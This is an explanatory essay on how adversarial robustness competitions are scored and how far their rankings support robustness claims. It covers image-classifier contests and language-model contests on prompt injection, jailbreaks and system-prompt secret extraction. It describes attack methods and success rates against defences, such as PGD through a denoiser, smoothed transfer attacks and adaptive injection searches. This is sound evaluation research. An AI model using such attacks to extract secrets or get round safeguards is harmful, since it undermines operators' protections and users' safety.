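Brendel and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme distances hardly affect it. In the example, the score would stay at 2.5 if image 5 needed a change of 60 instead of 6. More seriously, it would also stay at 2.5 if images 1 and 2 needed almost no change. Suppose one defence fails at a distance of 0.1 on 40% of images and at 5 on the rest, while another fails at 4 on every image. The first defence wins with a median of 5 against 4, although an attacker limited to a distance of 1 could fool it on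 40% of images and could not fool the second on any.

When an attack found no adversarial example, the organisers recorded the distance between the original image and a uniform grey one. When a defence produced an error instead of a label, the image was treated as adversarial. Each side's failures therefore counted against that side. In 2017, one failed batch removed an attack from every defence's score, but in 2018, if one attack failed, the other four still supplied a minimum distance. However, attackers could now gain by finding images that crashed a defence, which the 2017 rules had prevented. That may be fair, since a crash is also a failure in real use.

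### A top five that keeps changing

Scoring against the five best opponents is circular. The organisers need the best defences to identify the best attacks, and they need the best attacks to identify the best defences. A small example shows what can go wrong. It has only two entries on each side, and only the leading opponent counts. The numbers are the distances that each attack needs:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
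|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

Suppose each defence is scored only against the leading attack, and each attack only against the leading defence. If attack 1 leads, defence A scores 4 and defence B scores 2, so A takes the lead. Attack 2 needs a smaller change than attack 1 to fool A, so it becomes the leading attack. B does better than A against attack 2, so B takes the lead. Attack 1 does better than attack 2 against B, so attack 1 leads again and the cycle repeats, although nobody has submitted anything new. If both attacks count, A and B tie at 2.

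During the contest, teams could submit up to five entries a day in each track. The organisers tested each entry against the current top five on 200 images. They updated the top five twice and re-scored all the entries each time, because scores against different opponents are not comparable. This method directs attackers towards the strongest defences and saves computing time.

To find a top five, the organisers ran knock-out rounds:

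1. They tested every attack against every defence on 10 images and kept the better half of each side.
2. They tested the remaining entries on 20 images and again kept the better half.
3. They continued until 10 attacks and 10 defences were left, then tested these on 200 images to find the top five of each.
4. They scored all the entries against the top five.

The final evaluation used the same procedure, but with 500 secret images. Testing 100 attacks against 100 defences on 200 images, with 1,000 queries each, would have taken 2 billion queries. The rules allowed a defence 40 milliseconds per query, so the full test could have taken 925 days on one graphics processor. Brendel and colleagues put the maximum for the knock-out rounds at 82 days. Halving the numbers of attacks and defences leaves a quarter of the pairings, so the second round needs half as many queries as the first, even with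 twice as many images.

The early rounds are imprecise. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the median distance over 10 images has a standard error of about 0.4 times the standard deviation between images, compared with 0.06 times for 500 images. A clear leader is unlikely to fall into the lower half by bad luck, but an entry near the middle easily could.

In the final evaluation, all the defences meet all the attacks only in the first round, which uses 10 images. After that, a defence's score depends on which attacks are still in the contest. An attack that breaks one defence completely but is useless against most others may drop out before it can count against that defence. The circularity can therefore affect the final evaluation, although Brendel and colleagues state that it does not, on the grounds that all the defences meet all the attacks.

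The defence track had 352 participants, the non-targeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. Two teams finished in the top three of every track:

| Track | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Petuum-CMU | Wilson | JeromeR |
| Non-targeted attack | JeromeR | csy530216 | Petuum-CMU |
| Targeted attack | Petuum-CMU | ttbrunner | JeromeR |

All three winning defences used adversarial training. Petuum-CMU combined three networks trained with TRADES, then a new method. The contest's web page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, lists the five best non-targeted attack scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293, without team names. These distances make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because on the 0–255 scale a distance of 1.6 would allow a change of one level in only two values. On the 0–1 scale, a distance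 of 1.6 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 3.7 levels out of 255.

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues tested the winning defences and two baselines with four white-box attacks. Against these attacks, the winners kept only a small part of their advantage over the baselines. The winning query attacks were much closer in strength to white-box attacks than the organisers' baseline attacks were, so even 1,000 queries that return only labels can make a demanding test.

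### Who moves last

In the 2018 contest, attacks and defences had the same final deadline. An attack program could adapt to a last-minute defence by querying it, but the attackers could no longer rewrite the program. The other contests described here let one side move last.

When defenders move last, their defences may protect mainly against the attack they have already seen. *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) describes a contest for models that process financial transactions. In the defence track, 42 participants protected a model against the organisers' baseline attack. The best defence scored 0.72, better than the original model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores then stopped improving for a month, which suggested that the models had become fully protected against that attack. In a later tournament, the defences faced the participants' own, stronger attacks,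 and their scores fell back close to the baseline.

A 2021 competition at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, let attackers move last by fixing the defences and ranking only the attacks. Tsinghua University, Alibaba Security and the University of Illinois organised it as one of two contests with a total prize pool of $100,000, according to Su (2021) in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* explains that the aim was to encourage stronger white-box attacks that would reveal the worst-case robustness of different defences. According to *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, an entrant's account, teams received 15 defences based on adversarial training and had to write one general attack for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images. The organisers added hidden defences in the second stage, so tuning an attack to the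 15 known ones was risky. Fixed defences make attacks easy to compare, but adversarially trained models leave little room for improvement. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports that one entry lowered the accuracy of five such CIFAR-10 models by only 0.06 to 0.10 points more than AutoAttack did. The entry's main advantage was speed, since it ran the models less than a tenth as often.

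Brown and colleagues proposed a contest, Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, in which a defence wins only if nobody breaks it. The task is to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers have the defence's code and trained model, and may submit any picture, however much it differs from existing ones. A defence may decline to answer, but one confident mistake breaks it, provided that all the human judges find the picture unambiguous. To exclude defences that always decline, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days while attackers can win a small prize for breaking it. This gives attackers time to adapt to a finished defence, and a good average score can't make up for a weakness. But the contest doesn't rank the defences that fail, and survival is weak evidence unless capable people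 have tried hard to break the defence. Brown and colleagues therefore reserved the other half of the prize money for attackers. They also planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and expected many entries that would stop those three and few others.

Language-model contests can also let attackers move last. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran one for SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, and describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Each defence had to keep a language model from revealing a six-character secret in its system prompt, the instructions the model reads before a user's messages. In the first phase, teams wrote defences for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, using extra instructions and optional filters that checked or edited the model's answers.

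The attack phase began after the defences were final. Attackers could practise without limit on copies of each defence that held different secrets, then try to extract the real secret in chats that lowered their score. They could not read the defences, but they had time to learn how each one behaved and write an attack for it. The defenders could not respond, whereas the operator of a real system could repair a weakness after the first successful attack. The contest therefore measures how well a defence holds up without maintenance.

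### Scoring when every defence fails

A model that refuses every request never reveals its secret. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore tested whether each defended model could still answer ordinary questions from two standard benchmarks before the attack phase began, and checked the defences by hand. They set lenient thresholds and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences. This check has the same purpose as reporting clean accuracy for an image classifier.

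An attacking team that extracted a defence's secret received

Points = [ max(0, 1050 − 50c) + b ] · 0.85ⁿ

Here c is the number of scored chats the team started with the defence. The bonus b was 200 for the first team to extract the secret, 100 for the second and 50 for the third. The reduction was more gradual at the start so that time zones would matter less. The last factor depends on n, the number of teams that had extracted the secret so far, including this one. A team had ten guesses per secret and received nothing if all ten were wrong.

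Suppose team A breaks a defence first, with three chats, and team B breaks it second, with five. Without the early adjustment, A receives (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795 points and B receives (1050 − 250 + 100) × 0.85² ≈ 650. If a third team succeeds later, A's points fall to 676 and B's to 553. A would have 935 points if it were the only team to break the defence, and 217 if it were one of ten. The formula therefore gives teams more points for breaking defences that few others break, whereas the 2017 average gave every defence equal weight.

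Attackers scored nothing for breaking their own team's defences, and each team could enter one defence per model. To make up for this, the organisers dropped every attacking team's two lowest results.

The organisers ranked defences by the number of teams that had broken them, with the fewest first. Ties went to the defence that had given attackers the fewest points, then to the one that had stayed unbroken the longest. The organisers counted only each team's better defence, so the choice of model could affect the ranking. One of the winning teams noted that six of the seven best defences used Llama-2.

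All 44 defences failed at least once, so nobody would have won under the rule that Brown and colleagues proposed. Counting the teams that broke each defence still gives a ranking, but it depends partly on how many teams attacked each one. A defence that few teams attacked could rank above a stronger one that many attacked.

The published totals give three failure rates, depending on how failures are counted. Attackers obtained the secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats, or 4%. If all of a team's chats with one defence, including practice chats, count as a single attempt, attackers succeeded in 610 of 1,186 attempts, or 51%. If a defence counts as having failed once anyone obtains its secret, the rate is 100%. The 4% figure describes a typical chat, but an attacker who can keep trying has a much better chance.

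### Search budgets and aggregate scores

Newer contests use language models as attackers, so organisers must also decide how long an attack may last. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents Security Arena, a benchmark of 21 simulated tasks such as reviewing code or judging a research paper. In each task, the defending model reads text that the attacking model controls. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

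Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. With five battles for every task and pair of models, this made 945 battles. The table shows how often attacks had succeeded against each defender after a given number of rounds:

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
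| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test with one round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the models. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so they are not upper limits. The one-round figures may be too low, because all the rows come from the same battles and an attacker that knew it had only one round might have started differently.

The attackers gained more from learning from their earlier attempts than from trying repeatedly. In a separate test on three tasks, attackers with 15 tries succeeded in 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and in none of 36 when they could not.

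Memory can also help the defender. In another test, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the defender started afresh each round, and in 17 of 54 when it remembered the conversation. A rule against memory, like the one in the 2018 contest, can therefore make a defence look considerably weaker than it would be in use.

Over all 21 tasks, the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 was too small to be statistically significant, but this hid large differences on single tasks. Jain and colleagues repeated the tasks with the largest gaps, using 60 new battles per defender:

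| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an earlier user's password secret | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Judging a paper despite false claims of authority | 0% | 2% | 43% |

Gemini had the worst overall score, but it was the best of the three at protecting the password. An overall score is useful only if its mix of tasks resembles the intended use, so someone who needs a model for one kind of work should look at the result for that work.

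The definition of a successful attack can also change the ranking. The main check looked for forbidden content mostly in specific parts of the answer, and counted 25 attacker wins in 315 battles against Opus and 30 in 315 against GPT-5.4. A broader check, which searched the whole answer, raised the totals to 48 for Opus and 34 for GPT-5.4, so Opus went from slightly better to clearly worse. The broader check also counts answers that only repeat text the attacker already had, so it is not more accurate in every respect.

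Security Arena also included an open contest in March and April 2026. Teams wrote programs to control the attacking or defending model, and all used gpt-oss-20b. In 838 of the 18,422 final battles, the defender's program crashed, ran out of time or failed in a similar way. The contest counted all of these as wins for the attacker. Excluding them lowers the overall attack success rate from 23.2% to 19.6% and narrows the gap between the best and worst defences from 44.7 points to 26.5, so much of the original gap came from unreliable software. Organisers can count crashes as failures, as in 2018, but they should report them separately from successful manipulation.

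Jain and colleagues report that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single attacker, but the three together also fought three times as many battles. Against Opus, for example, they found 15, 3 and 7 successful inputs, all different, for a total of 25. If the best attacker had fought all the battles, it might have found more than 25. The comparison supports using a larger search budget, but it doesn't show that using different attackers works better than giving the best one more tries.

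### Fixed tests, adaptive attacks and a human contest

Organisers could avoid many of these problems by saving successful attacks and testing every new defence against them. This takes few resources and gives every defence the same test, but a defence's score then depends heavily on which model the attacks were found on, because attacks often fail against other models. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally fooled, but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. Transfer also varied between models. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

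*The Attacker Moves Second* compares fixed tests with adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's safety rules. For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attack they expected to work best and gave it plenty of computing time. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

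On the same benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rely on prompts, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The adaptive search did somewhat worse against one filter, succeeding 71% of the time.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly followed each original paper's test procedure, and a defence with a 71% rate may have faced harder or easier tasks than one with 95%. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the models that usually judge such tests can be fooled.

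An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON's design. Testing only the weaker attack would have made MELON look several times safer than it was, with 24% of attacks failing instead of 5%.

The study also included an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the fixed attacks never succeeded, and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In every case, at least one participant succeeded, despite limited information and feedback. The comparison favours the participants, because their 100% success rate combines the efforts of hundreds of people, while the 69% comes from a single search method, so it does not show that one expert would beat the search. For a public system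 that anyone can attack, though, the combined result is the relevant one, since a single successful attacker may be enough to cause harm. The researchers recommend that companies continue to test with people and give these testers the details of any defence in use.

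## Judging whether a high rank supports a robustness claim

A rank records how a defence did against particular attacks under particular rules, while a robustness claim usually covers much more. To judge whether the rank supports the claim, a reader can take five steps:

1. Write down the claim, with its dataset, distance, budget, attacker knowledge and accuracy.
2. Write down what the competition tested in the same terms, and add the scoring rule. Check that the competition entry is the model the claim is about.
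3. Compare attacker knowledge, budget and scoring rule. The rank supports the claim only if the competition was at least as demanding on all three.
4. Estimate how much the score would change with other images or other attacks.
5. Look for attacks that appeared after the ranking, and check that they keep to the limits in the claim.

The high-level representation guided denoiser, which won the 2017 defence track, is a good example because several groups later attacked it.

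### How the guided denoiser works

A denoiser is a neural network that tries to remove an attacker's changes before an image reaches the classifier. The usual training method compares the cleaned image with the original, pixel by pixel. The winning team, TSAIL, tried this first, with poor results. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, they report that under attack at a budget of 4/255, Inception-v3 classified 14.5% of images correctly without a defence and 20.0% with such a denoiser. The denoiser removed part of the attacker's change, but the rest grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it altered the prediction.

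The team therefore trained the denoiser on the classifier's reaction instead of the pixels. The loss is

Loss = ‖ f_l(x̂) − f_l(x) ‖₁

where x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned one, and f_l gives the values in layer l of the classifier. The classifier stays fixed, and only the denoiser learns. When the team used the logits as the layer, accuracy was 75.2% at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with 76.2% on clean images. Training took only 30,000 original images, from which the team made 210,000 altered ones.

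The cleaned images were further from the originals in pixel values than the adversarial images were. The denoiser cancelled part of the attack but also added changes that helped the classifier. It had learned to counteract the attacks in its training set, and the team noted that its performance depends on how well that set represents other attacks.

For the competition, the team trained on 14 kinds of attack, all with a budget of 16/255. They chose four existing networks, two of which had undergone ensemble adversarial training, and trained a denoiser for each. The entry averaged the four networks' logits.

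### Comparing the claim with the competition

The paper claims better robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks. The table compares its white-box test with the competition.

| | White-box test in the paper | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One denoiser and Inception-v3 | Four networks, each with a denoiser |
| Attacker's knowledge | Inception-v3, but not the denoiser | Public networks, but not the denoiser |
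| ℓ∞ budget | 4/255 and 16/255 | 4, 8, 12 or 16/255, drawn at random |
| Attacks | FGSM and a four-step version of it | 145 programs from the entrants |
| Scoring rule | Average over the two attacks | Average over the 145 attacks |
| Accuracy | 75.2% and 69.2% | 95.3% |

The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the attacks in its test were "oblivious" rather than white-box in the usual sense, because the team computed them on Inception-v3 without the denoiser. Both were also among the seven attacks the team had used to train the denoiser, though on different images. The competition was a harder test because other people wrote most of the attacks. But no attacker in either test could use the denoiser's gradients, so neither result supports a white-box claim.

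The accuracies in the last row are not comparable because the images differ. Inception-v3 misclassifies 23.3% of the paper's test images before any attack. The competition's organisers had chosen labels with the help of existing classifiers, which favours images that classifiers get right. *CAAD 2018* found that the winning entry misclassified only 1.7% of the 1,000 unaltered development images.

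### PGD through the whole model

The team's own tests followed the gradient of the classifier alone. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the team's released code and trained models to follow the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network without randomness, so standard PGD works on the combined model.

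Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, the smallest used in the competition, and the attack produced the target label for every image. Uesato and colleagues had already reduced the denoiser's accuracy from 75% to 0% with a budget of 2/255. The earlier tests had never used the denoiser's gradients, so it could look robust without masking them.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its true adversarial risk and the risk measured with that attack. In terms of accuracy, the denoiser's obscurity to the original test was 75 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues also suggest asking whether any given evaluation would find adversarial examples if the model had them. Transferring examples from the undefended classifier to the defended one fails this check whenever the two have different weaknesses.

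Neither group reports a result for the four-network competition entry, so the 0% is not a measurement of that model. But an average of four differentiable networks is also differentiable, so PGD can attack it in the same way. A claim that the entry resists white-box attacks would need evidence that averaging changes the outcome, which the entry's rank does not provide.

### The dispute over unaware attackers

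The competition's organisers argued that independent attackers who want to win test a defence better than its own designers do. Kurakin and colleagues add that even a large set of attacks is not enough if the designers prepared it in advance, because a new attack may work in a way they did not foresee. The denoiser's first tests illustrate the problem, because its designers chose the attacks and trained it on some of them.

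Athalye and Carlini argue that it is no use for a defence to be secure only against attackers who are unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner had introduced this "oblivious" attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Many older defences already pass that test, and any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know the kind of defence and lack only its exact parameters. Athalye and Carlini also report that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones.

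This criticism targeted the paper's white-box claim and applies less directly to the competition. The competitors knew they would face defences, and several attacked public networks with adversarial training, including two that the winning entry contained. They did not know that the entry would put a denoiser in front of those networks.

*CAAD 2018* describes a competition held the following year under nearly the same rules, and its writers won both attack tracks. They accept that the denoiser fails against white-box attacks, but argue that its 2017 result demonstrated "black-box robustness to existing transfer attacks". Uesato and colleagues similarly consider much of the reported progress against white-box attacks illusory, but count the denoiser as progress against black-box attacks and refer readers to the competition.

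The reply is correct about the average, but the competition's results contradict it as a claim about all existing transfer attacks. Every attack in the competition was a transfer attack, and one of them left the denoiser with 11.8% accuracy. The rank therefore shows that the entry resisted most transfer attacks that people had written by October 2017 without knowing about the denoiser.

That condition soon ended because the rules required entrants to publish their code, which let an attacker download the denoiser and run PGD on it. A company that keeps its defence secret might preserve the condition for longer, but it would then be relying on the algorithm staying secret.

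The two sides later moved closer to agreement. Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had helped to organise the competition, wrote the 2019 evaluation guidance with Athalye and Carlini. They recommended assuming a white-box attacker.

### Transfer attacks after 2017

The reply in *CAAD 2018* concerns existing attacks, so later transfer attacks can show whether the resistance lasted. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) first examined which parts of an image different networks rely on. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, while defended networks, including those using the denoiser or resizing and padding, relied on other regions. An attack fitted to the regions one ordinary network uses may therefore miss those a defended network uses.

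Their remedy is to raise the average loss over many slightly shifted copies of the image. This is close to expectation over transformation, but it costs much less. A classifier reacts to a slightly shifted image in nearly the same way as to the original, so the gradient for the shifted image is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Instead of computing 225 gradients for shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, the attacker computes one and smooths it:

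x′ = x + ε · sign( W ∗ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

Here W is a 15 × 15 grid of weights that are largest in the middle, and ∗ means that each pixel's gradient becomes a weighted average of the gradients around it. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients 3, −1 and 2, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The smoothed gradient of the middle pixel is 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the attack raises that pixel instead of lowering it. The formula shows a single step, but the smoothing works equally well at each step of an iterative attack.

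Dong and colleagues computed adversarial examples on four ordinary networks with a budget of 16/255 and ran them on the top three defences of 2017. The table shows how often each defence gave a wrong answer.

| Attack | Guided denoiser (1st) | Resizing and padding (2nd) | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 13.8% | 19.8% |
| Momentum attack | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Diverse inputs | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
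| Momentum attack, smoothed | 73.3% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Diverse inputs, smoothed | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% |

The strongest attack reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 17.4% and that of resizing and padding to 18.6%. It used no queries, no gradients from any defended model and no adversarially trained networks. It also stayed within the competition's largest budget, which the denoiser had trained on. The denoiser's resistance to transfer attacks in 2017 therefore depended heavily on how weak those attacks were. These figures are not directly comparable with the score of 95.3%, because the competition also used smaller budgets, at which the attacks would probably succeed less often.

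Against FGSM, the weakest of the five attacks, the defences finish in their official order, with the denoiser far ahead. Resizing and padding does best against the other four. The denoiser therefore beats it only against the weakest attack, and an advantage of that kind raised a defence's average score in the competition.

The diverse-inputs attack randomly resizes and pads the image while computing gradients, and the second-placed defence uses the same kind of transformation. The attack's 81.4% success rate against that defence therefore comes partly from this similarity. The smoothed momentum attack lacks this advantage but still succeeded on 68.3% of images.

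Three of the four researchers who developed the smoothed attack had been on the winning team in 2017. The competition gave them a reason to write strong attacks too, but no reason to spend another year studying the defences that resisted those attacks.

Attacks succeed less often when the attacker computes examples on fewer networks. With examples computed only on Inception-v3, the strongest attack fooled the denoiser on 38.3% of images and the resizing-and-padding defence on 36.8%. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports higher rates, also using Inception-v3 alone. As the number of repetitions per step increased from 5 to 10 to 15, its success rate rose from 50.4% to 66.1% against the denoiser and from 46.9% to 58.6% against resizing and padding.

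Two papers give averages that include the top three defences. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a success rate of 90.3% over six defences, with examples computed on four ordinary networks. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) reports 88.9% and 90.1% for two attacks over nine defences. These averages don't show how any single defence did. The 90.3% average, for example, could come from one defence giving wrong answers on only 42% of the images and the other five failing on all of them.

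*CAAD 2018* contains evidence against a broad reading of its own reply. Its tests allowed a budget of 32/255, twice the 2017 maximum:

| Attack | Aim | Guided denoiser | Resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, 7 steps | Any wrong label | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Network trained in advance | Any wrong label | 100% | 99.9% |
| Momentum attack, 1,000 steps | Target label | 0% | 0.84% |
| Smoothed momentum attack, 10 steps | Target label | 62.9% | 45.3% |

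The network trained in advance follows the approach Akiba's team used in 2017. TSAIL had said that adding this type of attack to the training set would probably improve the denoiser. Its success here does not refute a claim about budgets up to 16/255. The attacks in the table also had direct access to some of the networks inside both defences, but that access cannot explain the difference between the last two rows, because both attacks had it. The 2017 winner's targeted attack never reached its target label on the denoiser in 1,000 steps, but with smoothed gradients it did so for 62.9% of the images in ten steps. The writers could not explain why smoothing worked so well, but the regions that Dong and colleagues identified a few months later may be the reason.

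### How firm is a rank?

Testing a defence against later attacks helps show whether its score reflects robustness. The competition's ranking also depends partly on which images and attacks it happened to use, so the order could be wrong even by the competition's own criteria.

To estimate the effect of the images, take the share of the 145 attacks that a defence withstood on each image. The defence's score is the average of these 5,000 shares. A number that always lies between 0 and 1 and averages m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so the standard error of a score near 0.915 is at most

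√( 0.915 × 0.085 / 5,000 ) ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. It would be this large only if each image survived either every attack or none. If every attack on every image were an independent trial, the standard error would be about 0.03 points. The truth lies somewhere between, because some images are easier to attack than others.

The defences in third and fourth place were 0.29 points apart, and those in fourth and fifth were 0.14 apart. The gap between third and fifth was 0.42 points, about the same as the largest possible standard error, so a different set of 5,000 images could have changed the order of these three. However, all the defences faced the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the others, so part of the error cancels when two scores are compared. The organisers could use the results for each image to measure how much of it cancels. The winner led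 second place by 3.0 points, more than seven times the largest possible standard error, so a different set of images is very unlikely to have changed the winner.

The random budgets also add some uncertainty, because there were only 50 batches. For a defence with accuracies of 99%, 97%, 94% and 90% at the four budgets, the random draws give the score a standard error of about 0.5 points. All the defences shared the same draws, so this can affect their ranking only where one defence loses more accuracy than another as the budget grows.

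The choice of attacks adds more uncertainty to a score than the choice of images, and testing on more images doesn't reduce it. The third-placed defence averaged 91.5% across 145 attacks but fell to 26.7% against one of them, so its accuracies have a standard deviation of at least 5.4 points. If the attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, its score would have a standard error of at least 5.4 / √145 ≈ 0.45 points and at most 2.3. The winner's standard error would be at least 0.58 points. Both minimums are larger than the greatest possible error from the images.

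These figures are still too optimistic because the attacks were not a random sample. Many used the same public networks, and people who write attacks after a competition can study the winning defences. A later attack fooled the top three defences more than 80% of the time, which no standard error calculated from the 2017 results would have predicted.

Such attacks can leave the order unchanged. Summed over the 145 attacks, the denoiser led resizing and padding by about 430 percentage points of accuracy. Resizing and padding was only 1.2 points better against the strongest attack from Dong and colleagues, so reversing the order would take about 360 attacks with that gap. The denoiser could have kept first place even if both defences were useless against a well-prepared attacker.

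### Rankings at other budgets and with longer attacks

Benchmarks that use one standard attack avoid the problem of varied entries, but their rankings depend on the perturbation budget. Suppose defence A has 60% accuracy at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255, while defence B has 55% and 35%. A ranks first at the smaller budget and B at the larger one.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that defences often change rank under AutoAttack when the budget changes. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places across ℓ2 budgets, and on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places across ℓ∞ budgets. *GREAT Score* (2023) measured a rank correlation of 0.9485 between CIFAR-10 rankings at budgets of 0.3 and 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among ten models, swapping four pairs of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.95, and one of those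 pairs could be the top two. The ranking also changed when the same paper ran AutoAttack on generated images instead of the standard test set.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget instead of reporting accuracy at a single budget. With a minimum-perturbation attack, the tester can do this with little computation by counting, for each budget, the images that needed a larger change to fool the model. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image.

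Scionis and colleagues turn such curves into a single ranking. At each budget, they take the highest accuracy any defence reaches, and score each defence by its total shortfall from that level. In the example, A falls short by 0 points at 8/255 and 15 at 12/255, while B falls short by 5 and 0, so B ranks first. This method avoids choosing one budget arbitrarily, but it gives weight to budgets that a particular user may not care about. The 2017 competition's average over four budgets has the same advantage and drawback. If the claim names a budget of 8/255, the accuracy at 8/255 is the figure to check.

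The length of the attack is another hidden condition. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested 42 image encoders, networks that turn images into numerical descriptions, with PGD attacks of 10 and 200 steps. Accuracy under the short attack had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the further loss under the long one, so encoders that did well in the short test were about as likely as the others to lose a lot more accuracy in the long one. The ranking could still partly hold under the long attack, because an encoder that starts far ahead can lose more than its rivals and remain in front. But a good score against short attacks, such as the ten-step attack that won in 2017, is no sign that longer ones will do little further damage.

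A different measurement from the same short attack predicted the later loss better, with a rank correlation of 0.811. It measures, on a suitable scale, how much the attack reduces the correct answer's lead, even when the answer does not change. Organisers who cannot run long attacks could publish a figure like this next to the accuracy.

### Claims without a budget

For language models, the procedure often runs into trouble at the first step. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks and defences for these models have become harder to define, to solve and to evaluate than those for image classifiers. Several of their points affect anyone who wants to check a claim against a ranking:

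- There is seldom a perturbation budget. An attacker may write any text at all, and some threat models also allow the attacker to retrain the model.
- "Harmful" has no exact definition, so testers often ask another language model to judge the answers. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.
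- Companies change their models without notice. Someone who looks for attacks made after a ranking may find results for a system that no longer exists, or that has since received a patch against the attack.

Rando and colleagues also present opposing views. One is that researchers may be finding the work harder because they have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing a harmful answer might be simpler than classifying images, because the answer is unwanted in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, which makes it difficult even to define what the model must never produce.

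They advise researchers to say whether a study aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding and, if the aim is understanding, to choose a narrow problem with exact rules. The 2024 contest over six-character secrets fits that description, because checking whether an attacker has the right six characters requires no judge. A high rank in such a contest supports a claim about keeping short secrets, but a claim about general safety needs separate evidence.

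Others point out that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, because most models still produce harmful answers under attack.
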